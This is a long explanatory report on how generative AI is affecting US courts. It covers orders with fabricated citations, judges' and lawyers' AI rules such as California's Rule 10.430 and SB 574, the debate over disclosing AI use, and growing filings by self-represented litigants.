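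A murder case in Georgia turned out differently. Hannah Payne, who is serving a life sentence for killing a motorist in 2019, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor, Leslie, used AI to draft the state's briefs and a proposed order denying the request. The order the trial judge issued had nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point, according to the Georgia Supreme Court's opinion on FindLaw. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor who used AI gets suspended from Georgia Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Payne's lawyer told the justices at a hearing that he had not noticed them either. The justices nevertheless required the trial court to write a new order and barred both sides' lawyers from preparing it, according to Court TV's *Payne appeal sent back to trial court as justices sanction prosecutor*.

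In both cases the losing side failed to object before the judge signed. One likely reason for the different results is that Payne's lawyer had only overlooked the false citations, while Torres's lawyer had put them in the order. The stakes were also much higher for Payne.

### What the California court told judges

Buchanan wrote that it is "imperative for both the court and the parties" to verify the citations in every order, which means confirming that each case is real and supports the point it is cited for. The court published the opinion partly to make this clear to judges as well as lawyers. In a footnote, it recommended that the Judicial Council or other committees consider rules on checking citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft.

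On March 13 the court added a paragraph to that footnote. A state standard already told judges who use generative AI to check its output, including material others prepare for them. The standard seemed to the court to apply only when judges or their own staff use AI. The court said that judges who don't use AI need to check the citations in lawyers' proposed orders just as carefully.

Mixon published a different reading of the standard on the same day, arguing that "prepared on their behalf by others" covers an order drafted by a lawyer. The court's narrower reading fits the text better, because the sentence begins with a judicial officer who is "using generative AI", and nothing indicates that the San Diego commissioner was using it. The disagreement has little effect on the duty to check, since a judge who relies on an invented case makes a legal error under either reading.

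Saxena may have used "reprimanded" loosely to mean that the appeals court criticized the commissioner. Buchanan did not criticize the commissioner by name and acknowledged that trial courts must often rely on the parties to prepare orders. The commissioner has since become a Superior Court judge, according to the Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

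### A judge who had been warned

Twelve weeks after the dog case, another division of the California Court of Appeal reversed a ruling that relied on an invented case, in *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026). A mother in Fresno County had asked for a restraining order to protect her young son from his father, whom she accused of hitting the boy. The father denied it. Judge Irene Luna heard evidence over four days.

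The father's lawyer then filed a closing brief with two serious errors. It cited a 2005 decision, *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.*, that does not exist. A real 2004 case with that name is about changing a custody order. The brief also said that abuse must put the victim in reasonable fear of imminent serious injury. Under California law, that is only one of four kinds of abuse, and intentionally or recklessly injuring someone is another. The second error could have mattered more, because a judge who believed it might refuse to protect a child who had been hit but did not fear serious injury.

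The mother's lawyer pointed out both errors before the judge ruled. Judge Luna repeated them anyway, in a passage that matches the father's brief almost word for word. The passage calls her "Mother" where the brief uses her first name, but both are missing the same space after a section symbol, which led the appeals judges to suspect that the court had copied and pasted the text. The court never replied to the mother's request for a statement of decision, a fuller explanation of the ruling that California judges must provide when asked after a trial like this one.

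On May 28, 2026, the appeals court reversed the ruling and sent the case to a different judge. It quoted Buchanan's opinion on the harm that fictional cases do, but forfeiture was not an issue because the mother had objected in time.

Her lawyer's prompt objection preserved her right to appeal but did not prevent the mistake. The appeals court reversed the ruling more than 17 months later, and the dispute over whether the boy needed protection was still unsettled. The court quoted the rules against misleading judges but did not sanction the father's lawyer. It did not discuss disciplining Judge Luna or whether anyone had used AI. The opinion is unpublished, so it sets no precedent.

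### The Wingate and Neals rulings

In the two federal rulings on the panel's programme, the judges' own staff had used AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to both judges, Henry Wingate and Julien Neals, with questions. They explained what had happened in October 2025 letters to the director of the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts, to be passed on to Grassley.

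Judge Wingate's order of July 20, 2025 temporarily blocked a Mississippi law against diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information about the case. The order named people and organizations that were not parties, misquoted the law and cited declarations by four people who appear nowhere in the case, according to Grassley's (2025) letter to the judge. It also referred to a case that doesn't exist, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

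Neals's opinion, issued on June 30, 2025, concerned a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion attributed invented quotations to the defendants and to earlier decisions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges’ Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings* says the opinion also reported that courts had refused to dismiss some cases that they had dismissed. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission and without telling anyone. The judge's chambers and the intern's law school both prohibited this.

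The judges gave almost the same account of how the errors ended up in their rulings. Each normally puts draft opinions through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. In each case, someone posted an early draft that had skipped this review, and lawyers for the defendants noticed the mistakes. Neither judge explained how an unreviewed draft could be issued as a ruling.

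Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently. Staff must also print every cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft. Neals put the ban on AI research and drafting in writing and strengthened the review process.

These changes are reasonable, but they don't fully solve the problem that both judges described. Printing the cited cases would expose an invented case, but not a reference to a party who isn't in the lawsuit. A second clerk would probably catch that error, if the draft reached the second clerk. Both chambers already had a review process, and an unfinished draft bypassed it. Neither letter mentions an obvious safeguard, which is for the court clerk's office to post a ruling only after the judge has confirmed that it is final.

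On October 21, 2025, Wingate told the Administrative Office that he did not expect such a mistake to happen again. On October 22, 2026, a federal appeals court overturned his later order blocking the same Mississippi law and gave the case to another judge. Robinson (2026) reported the decision in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*.

### Should a court remove a faulty order?

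Both judges removed their faulty rulings from the public case record. The panel's organizers probably had this in mind when they listed "corrected" orders as a topic. Grassley objected and asked the judges to restore the originals so that the record would show what the courts had done. The committee said that Wingate had replaced his order with a backdated "corrected" version and dismissed the errors as "clerical".

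Wingate refused to restore the order. He wrote that it was never meant to be final and that people, including those without lawyers, might cite it in later cases if it remained available. He pointed out that the record notes the replacement and that copies of the original are kept by the clerk's office and attached to a motion in the case. He said that by "clerical" he had meant a failure to confirm information, not a mistake in the legal reasoning or the result. The word usually describes smaller errors than citing declarations by four people who had nothing to do with the case.

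Neals gave the same reason for removing the CorMedix opinion. A footnote in the final version says that the court "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" and withdrew it. The footnote doesn't mention AI or say what was wrong with the draft.

A court can address the fair concern that people will cite a bad ruling by stamping "withdrawn" on every page and keeping it available. Grassley has the better argument, especially about Wingate's order, which blocked a state law for three days before the replacement appeared. People who had to obey the order should be able to read it. The original is also the best evidence of how the error happened, and other courts need that evidence to avoid repeating it.

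The California appeals court was more open about its own change to the dog opinion. In its March 13 order, the court gave the date of the original opinion, identified the footnote, set out the new text in full and stated that the result had not changed. Openness was easier because the court was adding text rather than correcting an embarrassing error. But the same method would have worked for Wingate, who wrote that no policy covered how to mark a substantially altered opinion.

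After reading the letters, Grassley praised both judges for admitting their mistakes and called for permanent AI rules in the federal courts, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. His published statement did not repeat the request to restore the originals.

### Why crowded courts are exposed

A judge who has decided a case aloud still needs a written order. Asking one side's lawyer to write it saves the judge time, and some trial courts do this routinely, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) notes. Mixon says such orders are especially common in busy family courts. By the time the draft arrives, the judge has usually moved on to other cases and mainly needs to know whether it matches the decision, which it can do even if it cites an invented case.

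Suppose a family judge receives 20 proposed orders in a day, with two citations each. Looking up all 40 cases would take 40 minutes at a minute each. Reading enough of each case to see whether it supports the point would take three hours and 20 minutes at five minutes each. A judge with a docket like Yvonne Campos's on a busy day might have time to look up the cases but not to read them.

The quick check would have caught both false citations in the dog case, because neither led to the case it named. Many orders of this kind may not need citations, since their purpose is to record what the judge decided. A judge could tell lawyers to cite only cases the judge relied on at the hearing, so there would be far fewer to look up.

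| Ruling | How the false material got in | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| *Campos and Munoz* | The losing side's lawyer put it in a proposed order | Looking up two citations |
| *H. C. v. Contreras* | The judge's ruling repeated a party's brief | Acting on the other side's objection |
| *Payne* | A prosecutor used AI to draft a proposed order | Looking up and reading the nine cases |
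| Wingate's order | A law clerk used Perplexity, and a draft skipped review | Comparing the draft with the case file and the law, and looking up the cited cases |
| Neals's opinion | An intern used ChatGPT, and a draft skipped review | Reading the cited decisions and the defendants' own statements |

None of this proves that heavy caseloads caused the errors. Wingate mentioned "a very busy docket" but blamed a lapse in oversight. The two California opinions don't discuss the judges' workloads, and Judge Luna had given the restraining order case four days. Still, a shortage of time makes it tempting to adopt a lawyer's text and easier to miss a late objection.

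### Discipline of judges

There seem to be no public reports of an American judge being disciplined for relying on a false citation between April and early December 2026. Some cases may be private because judicial conduct bodies often handle complaints confidentially. Judges have so far mostly faced public embarrassment, reversal or the loss of the case.

Judicial discipline generally isn't meant for honest legal mistakes, which parties can appeal. If judges risked punishment for every wrong citation, they might be slower to admit errors. But an appeal costs money and takes time, and it helps only a party who notices the mistake. Discipline is most justified when a judge relies on an invented case after a warning, or keeps making the same mistake.

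A New York bill would make it easier to discipline judges. State Senator Michelle Hinchey introduced it in November 2026, according to the Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026). It would let judges use AI but treat "fabricated legal authority" in a judge's order as misconduct. The state's Commission on Judicial Conduct would decide how much the judge was to blame, whether the false authority affected the outcome and whether to impose a sanction. Hinchey says the law would be the first of its kind in the country and plans to push for it in the 2027 session.

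The bill is aimed at statutes and cases that don't exist, so it might not cover a real case that a judge misquotes or a real statute that a judge misstates. In the Fresno case, though, the misstated definition of abuse could have done more harm than the invented case. The bill also wouldn't apply to federal judges like Wingate and Neals.

Yvonne Campos may have been giving her own view of the risk when she spoke of discipline. She already avoids sanctioning lawyers because they could complain about her to California's Commission on Judicial Performance. A judge who signs an order that cites an invented case gives the losing side a much better reason to complain.

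## Which rules govern the use of AI by judges and lawyers?

On the day of the Stanford panel, California had binding rules on AI for its court staff and long-standing professional duties for its lawyers, but only advice for judges who use AI to decide cases. Federal judges also had only advice. Saxena's opening statement in the press report of the panel, that AI was arriving in courtrooms before the rules governing it, is right about judges' decisions but mostly wrong about court staff and lawyers. Yew's view, that courts had issued guidance faster than they had built the infrastructure to support it, is true more widely.

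Lawyers already had a duty not to mislead a court with invented cases when the State Bar of California issued guidance on AI in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release. The federal judiciary did not send guidance to its judges until July 31, 2025, eleven days after Judge Wingate issued his faulty order.

There is good evidence for Yew's point about infrastructure. *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026) reported that by March 20, 2026, most of California's 58 superior courts had decided to allow generative AI. Yet only about a dozen of the 51 that answered CalMatters said they used the main commercial tools. Some projects had to wait for the rules. According to the Judicial Council of California's *Minutes of Open Meeting* (2025), a committee recommended funding for 124 court technology projects in April 2025, but held back 20 with an AI component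 until it could check that they fitted the work of the state's AI task force.

These were the main texts in force on April 16, 2026:

| Text | Who it covers | Force | Disclosure of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Rule 10.430 | Court staff, and judges when they aren't deciding cases | Binding on courts | Required if a work for the public is entirely AI output |
| California Standard 10.80 | Judges deciding cases | Advisory | Judges should consider it |
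| State Bar of California guidance | California lawyers | Advisory, but interprets binding duties | Lawyers should consider telling clients |
| American Bar Association Formal Opinion 512 | Lawyers nationwide | Advisory | Sometimes required to clients, and to courts that ask for it |
| Federal interim guidance | Federal judges and staff | Advisory | Users should consider it |

### California's courts

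The Judicial Council of California adopted the rule and the standard on July 18, 2025, and both took effect on September 1. The council's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025) contains their text. Rule 10.430 required every superior court, every Court of Appeal and the state Supreme Court to adopt a policy on generative AI by December 15, 2025, unless the court banned the technology. The policy must cover everything court staff do with AI, but it needs to cover judges only for tasks outside their "adjudicative role".

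Each policy must prohibit entering confidential, personal or other nonpublic information into a public AI system and using AI to discriminate unlawfully. Anyone who uses AI material must take reasonable steps to verify it, correct its errors and remove biased, offensive or harmful content. If a text, image or recording for the public "consists entirely" of AI output, the court must label it, name the system and describe how it used the system.

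The first draft of the rule would have required disclosure whenever AI output made up a "substantial portion" of the work. Commenters asked what that meant, and one wanted to know whether it was a percentage of the text or any important part, however short. The task force that wrote the rule thought it was too early to define the phrase and replaced it with "entirely". As a result, a clerk who rewrites one paragraph of an AI-written notice apparently doesn't have to label it.

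In another comment, Judge Karnow of San Francisco pointed out that the draft applied only to courts that chose to permit AI, so a court that said nothing about AI could let its staff use chatbots without any policy. The comment led to a final rule that covers every court that hasn't banned AI.

The rule doesn't include a penalty or name an inspector, so each court has to enforce its own policy. The Los Angeles court warned that it might not have time to build the tools for this by September 1, and asked for six months. In response, the task force recommended the December deadline.

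Standard 10.80 covers judges' decisions. It has nearly the same list of precautions, but with "should" in place of "must". Six commenters wanted the council to ban AI for tasks such as writing opinions and orders. The task force refused, partly because a ban is hard to word. One proposal would have barred judges from using AI for any task that could affect the substance of a decision, which would have ruled out established legal research tools and even some grammar checkers.

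The task force also thought that California's Code of Judicial Ethics, which does bind judges, probably already prohibits them from having AI decide issues or write their opinions. It was less sure about research and outlining, and left those to each judge's discretion. It declined to define "adjudicative role", which leaves a good deal of room for disagreement about software such as Learned Hand, which drafts tentative rulings. A judge who reads the briefs and rewrites the draft has probably written the ruling, but it is hard to say how much rewriting is enough.

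### Lawyers and their fees

The American Bar Association (ABA) is a voluntary association, and its model rules of conduct bind lawyers only where a state adopts a version of them. Its Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies the model rules to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool well enough to use it competently and check its output as thoroughly as the task requires. They need a client's informed consent before they enter information about the client's case into a tool that learns from what users type, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter isn't enough to meet that requirement.

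The State Bar's 2023 guidance, *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, takes a similar approach. Lawyers must not put confidential client information into a tool without adequate security, and should consider telling clients that they plan to use AI. The guidance is advisory, but it is based on binding conduct rules. A lawyer who improperly discloses a client's secrets to a chatbot can be disciplined for breaching the duty of confidentiality, even though no rule mentions chatbots.

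Both texts allow lawyers to bill by the hour for time they spend writing prompts and checking results, but not for time that AI saves them. If a lawyer charges $400 an hour and AI cuts the work on a motion from ten hours to three, including the checks, the lawyer may bill $1,200, not $4,000. According to the ABA, lawyers generally can't charge a client for learning to use a tool that they will also use for other clients. The ABA also says it may be unreasonable to keep charging the same flat fee for work that AI has made much quicker. How much quicker the work must be is a matter of judgment, and a client who doesn't know that the lawyer used AI has no reason to question the fee.

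Neither text created a general duty to tell courts about AI use. Some judges have addressed this with standing orders, which are rules for their own courtrooms. The State Bar of California's training materials included one by Araceli Martínez-Olguín, a federal judge in Northern California. A lawyer therefore has to check what each judge requires.

As Yew said, the Judicial Council, the State Bar and the ABA had all issued standards. Only the council's rule was new binding law, and it does not address lawyers' fees.

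### Federal courts

The federal judiciary has not published its interim guidance on AI. The public knows about it mainly from an October 2025 letter to senators by the Administrative Office of the United States Courts (2025), which supports the federal courts. The guidance covers all federal judges and their staff, and cautions against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It recommends that they be extremely cautious when using AI for novel legal questions and independently verify everything it produces. Under the guidance, they should also consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom.

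All of this is voluntary, as MeriTalk's *Federal Courts Launch AI Task Force to Draft New Guidance* noted. The guidance only encourages courts to consider defining which tasks people may use approved tools for. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* reported that, according to Judge Xavier Rodriguez, who co-wrote the Northwestern survey, each of the 94 federal districts is responsible for its own AI policy. It also found that training had not kept up with judges' use of AI, which again supports Yew's point.

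Lawyers in federal court have firmer obligations. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a court paper, including a self-represented litigant, vouches that its legal arguments have a proper basis, and a judge can impose sanctions if the arguments lack one. The Administrative Office does not systematically track incidents involving AI, so Surden's figure of at least 1,000 could not have come from official statistics.

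### A family file in a public chatbot

Suppose a California judge has calculated that a father should pay $1,150 a month in child support. To check the amount, the judge uploads the confidential family file to a public chatbot. The file contains pay stubs, bank account numbers, home addresses and the child's date of birth.

Setting child support is part of deciding a case, so Standard 10.80 applies and the judge should not have uploaded the file. The standard's list includes every type of information in this example, but the standard is only advice and has no penalty. A research attorney on the court's staff who uploaded the same file would have broken the binding policy that Rule 10.430 requires the court to have, although the harm to the family's privacy would be the same.

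The judge could still face a complaint under the Code of Judicial Ethics, which the Commission on Judicial Performance enforces, but only if somebody found out about the AI use. Judges have to consider disclosure only when they use AI to create content for the public, and even then they don't have to disclose it. A private check of a calculation creates no such content, so the parents would probably never know.

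The judge could type in only each parent's income and share of time with the child, which would identify nobody in practice. But the standard lists "financial information" without an exception for anonymous figures, so a strict reader could still object. Using the state's child support calculator instead avoids the problem.

Switching off training may not be enough to make a chatbot acceptable. Under the standard, a system is public if anyone other than judges or court staff can access what the court enters, or can use it for training. "Court staff" includes contractors, so a company under contract to the court might qualify, but one that only sold the judge a personal subscription almost certainly wouldn't. Some of Campos's colleagues check child support math with Claude, but neither press report on the panel shows what they type in or what kind of account they use.

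### New York, Pennsylvania and Illinois

A judge in New York has less room for interpretation. The state's interim policy, announced on October 10, 2025, covers judges and other court employees (New York State Unified Court System, *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use*, 2025). It limits them to approved generative AI products and requires training (The Law Reporters, *New York State Courts Issue AI Use Policy for Judges and Staff*, 2025). It also applies to personal devices used for official work (CADE Project, *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*). A New York judge who checked a support order with an unapproved chatbot on a personal phone would therefore break the policy, whether or not the task was adjudicative.

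In September 2025, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court also limited court personnel to approved AI tools, according to Mealey's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Announces Interim Rules For AI Use By Courts* (2025).

An approved list is easy to understand, and it makes the court system, rather than a busy judge, responsible for examining a product's security. But somebody has to keep the list current. If the approved tools are slow or poor, judges may be tempted to use others secretly, much as some in San Diego turn to ordinary chatbots because CoCounsel takes too long. California's task force rejected a list because a tool can be acceptable for one task and not for another.

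*California Judicial Council implements rule for generative artificial intelligence use in court* (So, 2025) notes that Illinois was among the states that already had an AI policy when California adopted its own. The Illinois Supreme Court's policy, in force since January 2025, is the most permissive of these. It allows judges, lawyers and litigants to use AI as long as they meet their existing legal and ethical duties, and it rejects any requirement to disclose AI use in a pleading. California has since moved toward more restrictive rules.

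### Senate Bill 574

California's Senate Bill 574 was still a proposal at the time of the panel. The Senate had passed it 39–0 on January 29, according to Mellema's *California AI rules for lawyers and arbitrators pass senate, head to assembly*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Under the final text, published in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), lawyers must not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. They must keep confidential and personal information out of any system open to people they have not authorized, and take reasonable steps to verify AI output and correct its errors. They must also disclose their use of generative AI to the court "for all documents submitted to the court". Uploading a client's financial records to a public chatbot in January will break a statute if a lawyer does it, but will only depart from a standard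 if a judge does.

For a time, the bill had stricter disclosure rules for judges than for lawyers. According to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Misusing AI Targeted by California Senate Bill* (2026), the January version covered lawyers and arbitrators and wouldn't necessarily have required lawyers to disclose their use of AI. The June version still only required lawyers to consider disclosing it, but by then the bill also covered judges, who would have had to disclose whether they or anyone who helped research or draft a ruling had relied on AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) records an agreement to replace the judges' duty with a review of Standard 10.80 every two years. The final law is weaker still, because it requires the Judicial Council to "publicly revisit" the standard and revise it as necessary but sets no deadline or interval.

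Private arbitrators, whom parties hire to settle disputes out of court, got stricter rules than judges. They may not delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. Before they rely on AI-generated information from outside the record, they must tell the parties and, where practical, let them comment. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless lawmakers amended it, warning that safeguards could impede innovation. The association has a commercial stake because it offers an "AI Arbitrator" that can decide construction disputes if the parties agree.

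The new law should also change how lawyers check citations. A court paper may not contain any citation that a responsible attorney has not personally verified, even if it came from a colleague or an old brief. An earlier version would have required someone to have "personally read" the cited material, but the final version requires only verification and doesn't define it. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys’ generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) summarizes an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, which thinks reasonable verification may mean confirming that a case exists, is still good law and supports the point. This reading is better than requiring lawyers to confirm only that a case exists, which would miss the kind of misstatement that appeared in *Farris*. At five minutes a case, the fuller check adds an hour to a brief with 12 citations.

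Courts can enforce the citation rule through an existing law on sanctions, which gives lawyers 21 days to withdraw or correct a challenged filing. A lawyer could therefore cite an invented case, wait for someone to notice, and avoid punishment under that law by correcting the filing in time. Judges and the State Bar can still act under their other powers, but the 21-day period weakens the incentive to check citations before filing. The citation rule also doesn't cover self-represented litigants, who submit most of the fabricated citations that American courts have identified.

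The law also doesn't define "delegate the practice of law." The Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the law as prohibiting lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work" such as drafting briefs. Under that description, a lawyer could probably still start from an AI draft, as Howe did, if they then take over the analysis.

The State Bar has been working on binding rules of its own. It took public comment on proposed AI amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct until May 4, 2026. On September 3, California Courts Newsroom's *Use AI?* (2026) still described new rules for lawyers as "on the horizon". The State Bar does not seem to have announced a final version by early December.

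There is no permanent federal policy either. Sidney Thomas, the appeals judge who leads the judiciary's 24-member AI task force, said in September that it had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations. More guidance could follow within a year, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), relaying a Reuters report. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that a separate attempt to write formal federal AI rules was close to being shelved in November.

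### The argument over disclosure

People who favor disclosure want courts and opposing parties to know where to look for errors. In *Farris*, the file name of Howe's brief accidentally revealed that he had used CoCounsel, which led the judges to the invented quotations.

That worked because the file name was unusual. If 18 of the 20 briefs on a judge's desk carry the same one-line notice, the notice won't help the judge choose which to check. Senate Bill 574 makes this likely, since it doesn't distinguish between a lawyer who had AI write the whole argument and one who used it to shorten a paragraph. It also doesn't require lawyers to name the tool or describe the task, though California courts must do so when they label their own AI-generated work. Even a detailed notice doesn't make a citation accurate, and a lawyer who checks every case has to give the same notice as one who checks none.

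The California task force feared that an AI disclosure label would lead readers to think the material was unreliable or that no human had been involved, even if the label explained otherwise. One superior court commented that mandatory disclosure could create "an undue administrative burden" without much benefit to public trust, and would discourage appropriate uses of AI. Other commenters wanted courts to disclose all AI use, including in drafts that never reached the public.

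The case for disclosure is stronger for judges than for lawyers. An opponent can test a lawyer's argument by reading the cases it cites, and it doesn't much matter who wrote the argument. A judge must decide personally, but the parties can't tell from a ruling whether the judge did. If a party doesn't know that software suggested the outcome, as could happen in the Los Angeles pilot, that party can't ask what the judge did to check it.

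Judges can answer that they have never had to reveal which parts of a ruling a law clerk drafted, and that they are responsible for every word. They may also not know that someone used AI. Judge Neals's intern used ChatGPT without telling anyone, so an honest notice from the judge would have been wrong. The June version of Senate Bill 574 partly addressed this problem. It covered everyone who helped with a ruling, so judges would have had to ask their staff, and perhaps also the lawyers who draft proposed orders, whether they had used AI.

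Some judges prefer to focus on how people work. Pemberton (2026), in *Insights from The Judicial Perspective on AI and Legal Technology*, an account of a panel of three judges for the legal software company Everlaw, concluded that practical guardrails in chambers work better than blanket bans. Requiring staff to look up every citation would prevent more errors than requiring them to disclose that they used AI.

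Parties are entitled to a decision by the judge, so they have an interest in disclosure even if the ruling contains no errors. A reasonable rule would require judges to tell the parties when AI has recommended an outcome or drafted the reasoning, but not when it was used only for spelling, formatting or ordinary searches. Deciding which uses require disclosure would sometimes be hard, but no harder than deciding what counts as an "adjudicative role", which California's judges already have to do for themselves.

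## Will AI lighten the courts' load or add to it?

AI has probably added to the courts' load so far, at least in the federal courts, where the number of people suing without a lawyer has nearly doubled since chatbots spread. The federal figures largely support Klapper's prediction at Stanford that cheaper legal services would bring more lawsuits, and give much less support to the idea that software can relieve the courts.

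### Klapper's argument

The argument is that AI makes legal work cheaper, cheaper work leads people to bring more cases, and the number of judges stays the same, so judges need AI too. Saxena reported this argument without its conclusion, which is the business case for Learned Hand. Klapper has an interest in that conclusion, but it could still be right, and people with nothing to sell to courts also expect more lawsuits.

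The second step resembles the Jevons paradox. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that using a resource more efficiently can lead people to use more of it in total. In *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, Chang (2026) applies this to lawyers and expects AI to expand legal work.

The paradox holds only if demand responds strongly enough to the lower cost. Suppose AI cuts the lawyers' work on a typical case from 40 hours to 20. If the number of cases then rises from 100 to 150, total hours fall from 4,000 to 3,000 and there is no paradox. Cases have to more than double before lawyers work more hours than they did at the start. (Economists would say that the price elasticity of demand has to be greater than one.)

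Courts can be worse off even if the Jevons paradox doesn't hold. If AI halves lawyers' work on each case and the number of cases rises from 100 to 150, lawyers do a quarter less work overall, but the judge has 50% more cases, and the lawyers' writing tool doesn't help the judge read the filings. Klapper's argument therefore requires a smaller rise in cases than Jevons's, because any rise adds to judges' work unless they save time too.

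AI could also prevent some lawsuits. AI Frontiers' *Hyperlaw* suggests that lawyers will use AI to write more complete contracts, which settle in advance who is responsible if something goes wrong. That might reduce business disputes, but it would have little effect on the number of child custody or criminal cases.

### How much time would AI have to save?

Suppose a judge handles 1,000 cases a year and spends two hours on each. If AI cuts that time by 10%, the judge can handle 1,111 cases in the same 2,000 hours, so an 11% rise in cases uses up the saving. In general, if AI saves a share *s* of the time per case, a rise in cases of *s* ÷ (1 − *s*) uses up the saving.

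| Time saved per case | Rise in cases that uses it up |
|---|---|
| 4.4% (2 hours of a 45.5-hour week) | 4.6% |
| 17.6% (8 hours of a 45.5-hour week) | 21% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 80% | 400% |

The first two rows use the savings that judges and law clerks expected for 2026 and within five years in the Thomson Reuters Institute's 2026 survey. The last two correspond to legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's prediction that AI will multiply litigation by two to five. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) cites this prediction as a very rough estimate.

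The table assumes that new cases take as long as old ones and that judges spend all their saved time on cases. If new cases take longer, a smaller rise in cases will use up the time saved.

### What has happened to filings

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' cases and mass litigation. From 2005 to 2022, an average of 23,210 cases a year had a self-represented party. The number rose to 27,370 in fiscal year 2023, 31,478 in 2024 and 41,490 in 2025. By then, total civil filings were 14.4% above their earlier average, and self-represented cases made up 59% of the increase. By the formula above, judges would have to cut their time per case by about 12.6% to absorb the increase, or nearly six hours of a 45.5-hour week.

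The growth came from people who sue. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year before ChatGPT to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell. Growth was strongest where self-representation was already common, as in civil rights and foreclosure cases, and slight in fields like patents. One would expect this pattern if chatbots are good at helping people write a complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, but less useful for handling years of evidence and expert witnesses.

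Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, model how a person with a legal claim chooses between hiring a lawyer, suing alone and giving up. Suppose a lawyer costs $6,000 and wins half the time, while a person suing alone wins one time in five and spends effort worth $3,000 on the paperwork. With a $10,000 claim, either way of suing loses $1,000 on average, so the person gives up. If a chatbot cuts that effort to $1,000, suing alone gains $1,000 on average, and the court gets a new case. With a $15,000 claim, the person would have hired a lawyer before the chatbot but now does better alone, so the court has the same number of cases, but one more of them is brought without a lawyer.

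Most of the growth seems to be new cases. Filings by people with lawyers did not fall, and Zhang and colleagues found that households' spending on legal services stayed above its pre-pandemic trend. But Shah and Levy point out that new clients could be offsetting the loss of old ones.

None of this proves that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations. Household debt has grown, and people who fall behind get sued and can't afford a lawyer. The Trump administration also cut back federal enforcement of consumer and civil rights law, leaving people to sue for themselves.

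Debt does not explain the growth well, because people sued over debts are defendants and the growth was among plaintiffs. Financial hardship could still stop a plaintiff from hiring a lawyer. Weaker enforcement may have contributed in 2025, but the self-represented share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5% in fiscal year 2024, which ended before the administration took office.

Zhang and colleagues used prisoners as a comparison group because most have little access to chatbots. Across 89 federal districts, self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among other litigants than among prisoners, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. The comparison rules out causes that affected both groups equally, but it doesn't rule out consumer debt, since prisoners are also less exposed to car loans and credit card bills.

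The timing also suggests that AI is a cause. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of plaintiffs without lawyers was almost flat before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. It then climbed by about three percentage points a year, with no clear jump at the launch, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal year 2025. A technology that people take up gradually would produce that pattern. AI is probably the main cause, although no study has isolated its effect.

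Shah and Levy also ran a commercial AI detector on 200 complaints from each year. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. One false alarm in 800 complaints is reassuring, even though such detectors have a poor record, as Georgetown Law points out, especially with people whose first language isn't English. The sample included lawyers' complaints and probably had too few by self-represented litigants, so 18% is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI.

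### Where the 49 percent comes from

Some coverage of the Los Angeles pilot of Learned Hand quoted a 49 percent rise in filings. That figure covers only employment lawsuits filed by people without lawyers. It comes from Fisher Phillips, which *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) describes as an employer-side law firm.

According to Fisher Phillips' *The ChatGPT Plaintiff* (2026), these rose from 4,100 to 6,400 in a year, "a 49% jump", but an increase of that size is 56%. Rounding can't explain the gap, because even a rise from 4,150 to 6,350 would be 53%. The firm compiled the data itself and doesn't explain how.

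Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI-Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation* cites a lower count from the legal data company Lex Machina, which found 4,388 federal employment suits by self-represented plaintiffs in 2025, up from 2,052 in 2021. Fisher Phillips's count may be higher because it included state courts.

Cohen-Sasson found that self-represented plaintiffs of every kind, not just employees, filed an average of 4,152 federal civil cases per quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, and that their share of filings rose by 49.5%. Those numbers are very close to the law firm's. This may be a coincidence, but the firm could also have mislabeled figures for all civil cases. Either way, the 49% figure is a poor guide to what the Los Angeles court should expect.

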